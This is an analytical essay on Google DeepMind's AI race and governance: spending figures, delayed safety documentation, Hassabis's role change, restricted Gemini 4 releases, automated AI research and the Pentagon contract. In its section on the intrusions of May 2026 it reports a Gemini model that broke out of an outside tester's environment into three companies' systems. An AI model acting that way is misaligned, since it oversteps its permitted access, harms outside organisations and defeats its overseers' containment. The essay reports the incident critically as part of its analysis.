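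If that is right, one of Alphabet's controlling shareholders was steering money and computing power towards self-improving AI in the same months that Hassabis was warning about its risks. The claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Google declined to comment on Brin's involvement. Reuters explained the term as the point where technology "can improve without human intervention", but Brin may have meant something much more limited, such as better coding agents. Hassabis does not object to building such a loop, so the conflict is over how fast to build it.

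### What Alphabet spent

Alphabet's capital spending, most of which buys servers and data centres, hardly rose in the first year after ChatGPT. Since then it has grown sixfold:

| Year | Capital spending | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | 63% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | 74% |
| 2026 (plan) | $195–205 billion | 113–124% |

The 2026 figure is Alphabet's July plan, as SiliconANGLE reported it. In February, the company had planned to spend $175–185 billion. The midpoint of the July range is almost $550 million a day.

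This spending covers more than Gemini, because the same machines run search and YouTube, and Google rents many of them to cloud customers. Even at this rate of spending, the lab was short of chips. Two of Reuters' sources said that areas such as coding had received too little computing capacity because the supply was limited and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed with one another. Google Cloud and DeepMind had also disagreed about who should get the chips.

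The spending makes a slowdown more expensive, because chips lose value even if nobody trains a model on them. Google could still slow down, since it could use much of the equipment to serve customers instead.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing documents

The clearest case of Google releasing a model before publishing its safety documentation was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". In mid-April it published a short model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and testing, and at the end of that month it added details of its safety evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore spent nearly all of its three weeks at the top of Epoch's index without public safety documentation.

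Google was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in the assessment.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking those commitments. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they warned that the release set a dangerous precedent. Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. TIME reported that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

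Google's defence has some merit. The Seoul text doesn't set a date for publication, and Google had tested the model, though it hadn't published the results. The company had also said it would publish fuller documentation when a model became generally available, which for 2.5 Pro was in June. But the public could already use the model, and calling it "experimental" didn't stop anyone from misusing it. And if the duty to publish starts only when Google says the experiment is over, Google can choose when that duty begins.

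Google has since become much more open, as its report on Gemini 4 Argon shows. Hassabis ran the lab during the 2.5 Pro dispute, so that lapse can't be blamed on colleagues who took over later.

### The intrusions of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies while an outside organisation was testing it. Google confirmed this in September.

A model that breaks into a real company because it can is dangerous even if the tester left it a way out of the test environment. In that case the tester may have been partly at fault, but Google is still responsible for how its models behave. When Hassabis spoke in October of "early warning shots" from hacking agents, he could have cited Google's own model as an example.

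Four months is a long time to wait for confirmation in this field, nearly as long as the average gap between major Gemini releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If the public had known by June what Gemini had done, other labs might have checked the containment of their own tests sooner. A company has good reasons to investigate first and to let the victims repair their systems, but those reasons would better explain a delay of weeks than one of four months.

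### The model that Google shelved

Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at the May conference where Hassabis spoke of the "foothills of the singularity", and promised to release the model in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, then shelved the model and moved on to Gemini 4.

Google reportedly delayed its flagship model by two months because of its performance, not out of caution. Reuters' sources said internal tests showed the model still lagging rivals in areas such as coding, and three DeepMind engineers told Nolan much the same. One of them traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals concentrated on coding agents.

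In August, a Google spokesperson said only that 3.5 Pro was in testing, that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, and that it was already working on the next generation. Nobody quoted in either account mentioned safety, which was OpenAI's stated reason for holding back Astra.

By then, Google's strongest released model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Hill-Smith told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google had not released a new flagship since February, so for seven months it was in effect moving more slowly than its rivals. Google did not want to slow down, and falling behind made its leaders push harder.

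Google was also losing people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for leaving, including frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in a company about to go public.

### August 2026

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In the memo, quoted in Gruber (2026), Hassabis wrote that AGI now felt "close at hand" and that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right". As chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, he would stay in London, work with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise on models and research. He would have few direct reports, according to *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership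 shakeup* (The Indian Express).

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, from Gemini's development to the app, and a Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on its major decisions. Five sources told Reuters that he had already been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed over most of Gemini's management soon after the project started in 2023. This supports Peers's claim that Hassabis wasn't really running the lab day to day, at least for Gemini.

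Pichai's message, which The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum* prints in full, stressed speed. "We have to accelerate all this work," he wrote, and later, "We have to continue to move fast". He added that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI, and that the new arrangement would let Google do both.

Until August, Hassabis both warned about the race and had the authority to delay a Gemini model, whether or not he used it. That authority then went to Kavukcuoglu, whom Hassabis could advise but who answered to Pichai, and Pichai wanted acceleration. Hassabis gained time to talk to governments. If he is right that no lab can safely slow down alone, he may do more good that way than by holding back one company's model. But he lost his most direct means of making Google act on his warnings.

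Hassabis gave the closeness of AGI as his reason for the change, and Pichai said the two had long discussed such a role. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that Google did not cite the late model as a reason. One of Nolan's engineers thought the delay might have hastened the change, because Google usually responds to poor performance by reorganising. These accounts are compatible, since Hassabis could have welcomed the change as a chance to think about AGI and Google as a way to speed up Gemini.

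Senior people in Google Cloud did, according to a Reuters source, because they expected a more product-minded Gemini. People who had worked with Hassabis said he had sometimes worked against plans that might have earned Alphabet money or improved its position in the race. His allies denied that he neglected the business. If he slowed Google down, he seems to have done so at least as much for the sake of science as for safety.

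Investors were displeased, and Alphabet's shares fell 4%. In London, staff worried that the lab was losing its independence. Kavukcuoglu works in California and does not have the title of chief executive. At a meeting the next day, the two men said that several non-technical teams would move into the parent company. Google disputed that power was shifting and said the lab would keep its research autonomy.

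### Thirteen days of restricted access

The first big releases under Kavukcuoglu were more careful than the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that when Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it gave access only to a small group of testers and let them focus on defending against cyberattacks. They joined through the Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners, which Flynn (2026) had announced four weeks earlier in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

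Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model product, told CNBC that Google started this way because it gave the company "more confidence" and put a model that was strong in cyber defence into defenders' hands as soon as possible. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* lists what Google wanted to work on before a wider release, including preventing misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, monitoring the model's reasoning and actions so that Google could stop the model, and hardening the company's test environments, which was sensible after what had happened in May.

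Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers on 13 October. It also released Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable model that can work on a problem for days, in stages. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that selected security specialists got it on 28 October, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can also help someone exploit them. In tests without its usual guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2% at discovering vulnerabilities and 54.8% at exploiting them. Google released it more widely on 10 November, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports.

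Both restricted periods lasted 13 days, though Google had not announced an end date for either. Two cases are weak evidence, but the identical length looks more like the result of a schedule than of waiting until the safeguards were good enough.

Thirteen days is also less than half of the 30-day review that Hassabis suggested in July. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Google took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release and officials may have had the models earlier. Thirteen days gives defenders a useful but short head start. Engadget reports that Carbon's first users quickly found unknown vulnerabilities, but software companies still have to write and test fixes, and their customers have to install them.

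Google was competing hard at the same time. It initially charged developers half price for both models. By Google's own figures, Argon scored 77.9% on a software engineering test, against 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Voice of Sikkim says Artificial Analysis reportedly rated Argon level with Astra overall, which would be a big recovery since August.

The restrictions did not slow Google's own use of Argon, which thousands of employees already had. By mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, Google said Argon had helped its agents submit over 35% more code, while nearly a third fewer changes had to be undone. Argon had also helped make Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, run more efficiently.

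### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left Google on the day Hassabis changed jobs. He took with him Sanjay Ghemawat, who had helped him build Google's early search systems; Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him; and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected.

The four founded Discovery Loop to automate research, starting with machine learning. According to Discovery Loop's *Continuous Exploration*, the company plans to use its automated researchers to improve its own technology before it turns to medicine or solar energy. This business plan is a form of recursive self-improvement, although it does not require removing people from the process.

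Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December 2026 that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff. He wrote that its agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure, and that "we're starting to close the loop". He apologised for the pun, so the phrase shouldn't be given too much weight. He also claimed that his staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he didn't name.

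Dean did not say what counts as one loop. If each loop produces one result, 5,000 in four months is about 42 results a day, or roughly one per staff member. At that rate, people could still look at every result before the agents built on it, but they could not if the company ran thousands of experiments at once, as it wants to.

*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Alphabet and Geoffrey Hinton among the investors. Hinton had been asking for a tough independent regulator weeks earlier. Google will supply Discovery Loop with cloud computing and work with it on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Google's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't apply to models that other companies build, so Alphabet is now helping to pay for automated AI research that its own safety rules don't cover.

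## Why do leaders who warn of a race stay in it?

Hassabis, critics, colleagues and former employees answer this question differently. The five most common explanations are that no lab makes the world safer by slowing down alone, that a careful lab has to be at the frontier to have any influence, that the warnings are good for business, that the lab's leaders don't control Google's speed, and that the benefits of AGI are worth the risk.

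Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. The history of earlier promises, mostly about military work, is a useful test of the predictions about how much influence DeepMind's leaders have within Google.

### Slowing down alone

Hassabis, who ran the lab at the time, told Axios in February 2025 that "powerful agentic systems are going to be built" because they would be more useful economically and scientifically. By his account, if somebody will build them anyway, a lab that stops only takes itself out of the race. He made a more formal version of this argument at Stanford, where he described a prisoners' dilemma.

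Simple arithmetic supports him. The world gets AGI when the fastest lab builds it. If Google is 30 months away and its nearest rival is 31 months away, a one-year pause by Google delays AGI by one month. If Google is in second place, its pause doesn't delay AGI at all.

That calculation covers only the date, though. Google's releases make its rivals hurry, as Gemini 3 did with OpenAI, so a slower Google might mean a slightly slower OpenAI. A lab can also reduce accidents with its own models without anyone's cooperation, even if it can't reduce the danger from whoever builds AGI first. If the testers had contained Gemini properly in May 2026, it would not have broken into three companies, whatever OpenAI was doing at the time.

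Someone who holds this view should push for a joint slowdown and take any step that makes one easier without losing much ground. Hassabis has pushed for one, through his proposal for a standards body and his answer at Davos about a pause. Google has taken fewer of these steps. It hasn't named the rivals whose agreement it would need, and it hasn't matched the pledge on embedded evaluators that two of those rivals have made. Letting evaluators in might put trade secrets at risk, but it wouldn't set Google back by months.

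### A seat at the table

Anthropic has long justified its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among those at the frontier. It argues that such developers can then show that safety measures work, and that governments will ask them for advice.

Hassabis has made a similar argument about his place inside Google. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help make decisions when a safety issue came up. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab until June 2026, quotes and disputes the remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

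These claims are about two different tables. Hassabis clearly has a place at the one where labs and governments discuss standards, as his months of briefings before the July proposal showed. It is harder to say how much he owes that place to Gemini. Geoffrey Hinton, who like Hassabis has a Nobel Prize, still gets a hearing for his warnings even though he left Google in 2023 and runs no lab. But Hinton can't offer a government a frontier model to test or promise that a large company will follow a new standard.

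If the argument is right, a careful lab will use its position to set a higher standard than its rivals. Google has done so with its long report on Gemini 4 Argon and its double-blind pilot, but not on embedded evaluators.

The argument also has no clear limit. If influence depends on being at the frontier, almost anything that keeps a lab there can count as a contribution to safety. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that "being at the frontier is priority zero", as Mathur reports. He gave the technology's importance as his reason. But a lab that wants to be at the frontier for safety's sake needs to say what it would not do to stay there.

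### Are the warnings good for business?

On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley Park summit, Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He wrote on X that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI", and he predicted that their rules would regulate open-source AI out of existence.

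Hassabis replied two days later in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago carried under the headline *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, and he denied that the company was seeking regulatory capture. He listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling AGI and giving it the right goals. He wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

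Both men worked for companies with a stake in the answer. Meta was giving its models away, and rules against open models would have hurt it, while Google sold access to closed models. These interests don't make either man's argument wrong.

If LeCun is right that the warnings exist to burden small competitors, the rules that Google's leaders propose should fall hardest on those competitors. Hassabis's July 2026 plan exempts most startups, which counts against this. The plan fits LeCun's accusation about open source better. It would cover open models at the frontier, and a compulsory test would probably be harder on their developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

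Hassabis's October 2026 remark that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which The Free Press Journal reported, is also hard to explain by Google's interests. A company that wanted heavy rules to keep others out would be unlikely to say this. A company that wanted no rules might say it, but its leader would not have proposed compulsory tests three months earlier. Anyone who explains both statements by Google's interests needs to specify which interest, because otherwise the explanation would fit anything Hassabis said.

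A milder version is that warnings raise a company's standing, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. This may work on investors, but it works less well on the public, since AI tools are "deeply unpopular" in America, according to Mint's copy of the *Wall Street Journal* profile. This bothers Hassabis, who wants to cure cancer so that people feel the benefits of AI in their own lives. The timing also fits this version poorly, because Legg named AI as his top risk for the century in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and had nothing to sell.

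### Who sets the pace?

Some of the lab's staff think its leaders warn sincerely but no longer decide how fast Google develops AI. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while before August 2026. Another said they had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, but described Sergey Brin as "incredibly hands-on". A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was present, covered the London and Mountain View time zones, and visited California regularly. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases.

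If this is right, there should be cases where the lab's leaders wanted Google to go more slowly and the parent company overruled them. No such case involving a Gemini release is public.

Some evidence, however, suggests that Google did not force Hassabis into the race. About five months after ChatGPT took off, he described the situation to Mallaby as "wartime" and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby blames the market more than any executive, and concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

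The explanation also fits some leaders better than others. Hassabis and Legg may have little say over release dates, but Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the lab's major decisions. When he took over, he wrote in a memo that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity", Axios reported. He also told the *Financial Times* that Brin's involvement had added focus, according to Mint.

### What AGI is for

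In October 2026 Hassabis, as Alphabet's chief scientist, repeated an old DeepMind motto to the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He said he saw "hard things, but not impossible things" in curing cancer. In his July essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he expected AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and thought resources might stop limiting human progress.

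Living standards in the United States rose about fivefold over the century after 1870. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, calculated that the change Hassabis described, ten times as much in a tenth of the time, would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of 48% a year. Hassabis was surely speaking loosely, but he does expect an enormous change.

Hassabis was more concrete in a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). For more than twenty years he has wanted to build a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for researchers to try out experiments on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory. They would then use the laboratory only to confirm the results. He would start with a biological pathway, then model a yeast cell, and only later attempt anything more complicated.

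These benefits are a good reason to build AI. They are a much weaker reason to build it quickly. Suppose AGI would bring the same benefit every year until some date *T* years from now, that it has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe that wipes out those benefits, and that a one-year delay would lower this probability by *d*. Delay is the better choice if

(1 − *p* + *d*)(*T* − 1) > (1 − *p*)*T*

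which simplifies to *d* > (1 − *p*)/(*T* − 1). If *p* is 10% and *T* is 100 years, waiting is worth it if it makes catastrophe about 0.9 percentage points less likely. If *T* is only 20 years, it has to make catastrophe 4.7 points less likely.

The size of the yearly benefit drops out of the formula, because a larger benefit increases the loss from waiting and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. A catastrophe would also destroy much of what people already have, which lowers the threshold further. But someone with cancer today can't wait for the long-run average, and may reasonably choose a short *T*.

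Hassabis seems to accept something like this, since he said at Davos that a slightly slower pace might be good. His belief in the benefits can explain why he builds AGI, but he needs another reason to build it at Google's speed.

Not all the benefits depend on AGI, either. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known protein structures and predicted some 200 million more. Hassabis told Manyika that today's techniques suit a problem if it has a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. A lab could work through many such problems without building a general system. Hassabis may well need AGI for the originality he finds missing in today's systems. If cures were the only aim, though, Alphabet would probably move computing power from Gemini to systems like AlphaFold. Hassabis is moving his own time in that direction, but Alphabet hasn't announced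 any such shift in its spending.

### What Google promised in 2014

Google paid $650 million for DeepMind in 2014. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, though it never publicly named the members. According to *Book review*, Mustafa Suleyman had pressed harder for one than DeepMind's other leaders had.

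The founders evidently didn't think these promises were enough, because DeepMind's senior managers spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that they proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story three weeks later. According to its account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, the managers had wanted more autonomy because their research was sensitive.

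Under the arrangement that remained, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years to find the best way to support its research, and that it had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

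DeepMind's leaders worked for years to get a particular safeguard and didn't get it. This is the strongest evidence that the parent company has the final say. It doesn't show that the leaders wanted to slow down, since an independent DeepMind might have raced just as hard.

It also bears on the argument for having a seat at the table. Hassabis told Mallaby that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", through rules that would hold whoever was in charge, and later put his energy into "creating real trust". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a longer account of his resignation, Turner points out that Hassabis reached this view only after Pichai had refused him the independent structure.

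Hassabis, quoted by Turner, defends relying on trust by arguing that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". OpenAI's history supports him, since its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with shares in the company, friends among his colleagues and nobody watching. Turner's reasoning is stronger, though neither boards nor executives have a good record.

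### The weapons clause

In its 2018 AI principles, Google listed applications for which it would not design or deploy AI, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The company wrote the list after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. In the same year, Google dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion defence contract, partly because of the principles, though it also said it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

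On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and Manyika announced new principles without the list of bans. Google would instead judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. They wrote that countries were competing globally for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

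About a week later in Paris, Hassabis warned Axios about nations competing over AI, which he had just cited as a reason to drop a limit on Google's own conduct. Dropping the limit is what his account of the race would predict, and it is also a fair example of the harm he was warning about.

Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that this can't be true, because Hassabis himself had announced the removal of two bans from the document. Perhaps Hassabis meant that the underlying values were the same, but employees who had relied on the bans had still lost them. Turner also objects that weighing costs and benefits case by case isn't a principle, because a principle is a commitment made in advance to hold even when breaking it looks attractive.

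One argument for Google's position is that a ban on weapons can also rule out defensive systems that many people would want a democracy to have. Turner's own proposal to the company allowed missile defence. The two sides disagreed more about whether to write down the limits beforehand than about whether to work with armies.

Hassabis's name was on the announcement, which fits poorly with the idea that Google simply overrules DeepMind's leaders. It isn't public whether he argued for or against the change inside the company.

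### The Pentagon agreement

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI agreed to a deal with the Pentagon.

Turner tried to keep Google from following. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a seven-member review body. The body could only give advice and delay a deal by at most ten days, but any time executives overrode it, the override would appear in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. He sent the proposal directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They passed him on to more junior colleagues and never gave him a verdict, according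 to *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

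The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, it also contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner says this language doesn't bind the Pentagon because it uses "should not". In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

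Turner left on 9 June. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, followed later that month. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse.

Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports the statement and adds that Google had earlier pointed to the restrictions in its agreements. Turner himself reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and he accepts that the review process can constrain Google, at least sometimes.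 But reviewers need to know what a project is for, and an agreement for all lawful uses doesn't require anyone to tell Google.

The contract is the best available test of whether Hassabis's position gives him influence over Google's decisions, although it does not concern self-improving AI. It raised an important ethical question, he was chief executive of the lab that made the technology, and both he and the lab had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. If Turner describes the contract correctly, it contains no binding restriction. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

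The agreement is also relevant to whether one company can usefully slow down alone. Anthropic's lone refusal was costly, and the Pentagon got what it wanted from other suppliers, as one would expect from Hassabis's account. While the outcome was still open, Turner drew a different conclusion, that if Google also refused, the Pentagon would have fewer good models to choose from and more reason to negotiate. A single refusal may achieve little beyond making the next one easier, and Google was well placed to refuse next.

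### Actions that would tell the explanations apart

An action is evidence of a company's motives only if a company with other motives would be less likely to take it. Suppose you think Google's leaders are equally likely to be willing or unwilling to give up a real advantage for safety. Suppose also that willing leaders would hold back a finished model in a given year with 60% probability, and unwilling leaders with 5%. If Google holds one back, the odds that its leaders are willing rise from even to 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the odds fall only to about 0.4 to 1, because even willing leaders often wouldn't hold back a model in a given year. The absence of such sacrifices is therefore evidence against Google, but much weaker evidence than their presence would be in its favour.

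| Action | What it would suggest | Has it happened at Google? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished, competitive model for safety while rivals sell theirs | Its leaders think slowing alone can help | Only for 13 days at a time, with Gemini 4 |
| Naming the rivals and the checks that would make it slow down | It wants a joint slowdown enough to be held to one | No |
| Publishing a level of ability at which it would stop training | Staying at the frontier has a limit | No |
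| Backing a rule that costs Google more than its rivals | The warnings don't just serve the company | No known case |
| One of the lab's leaders publicly opposing a decision by Google | The leaders don't set the pace | Not over the speed of Gemini |
| Moving a large share of computing power from Gemini to science | The benefits are the main reason | No known case |

Jeff Dean came closest to public opposition, though over military AI rather than the race. While he was Google's chief scientist, he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. After Dean left in August, Turner, who had wanted him to threaten to resign, added a note to his essay crediting him with honouring the 2018 pledge. Turner also noted that no public information links Dean's departure to the agreement.

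Other labs have shown that some of these steps are possible. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI held back Astra. Either company may have had a commercial motive, but both gave something up.

Google would give up far less by publishing a condition for stopping, because it would not have to do anything until the condition was met. Michaël Trazzi asked for roughly that during his hunger strike in 2025, and Google has still not published such a condition.
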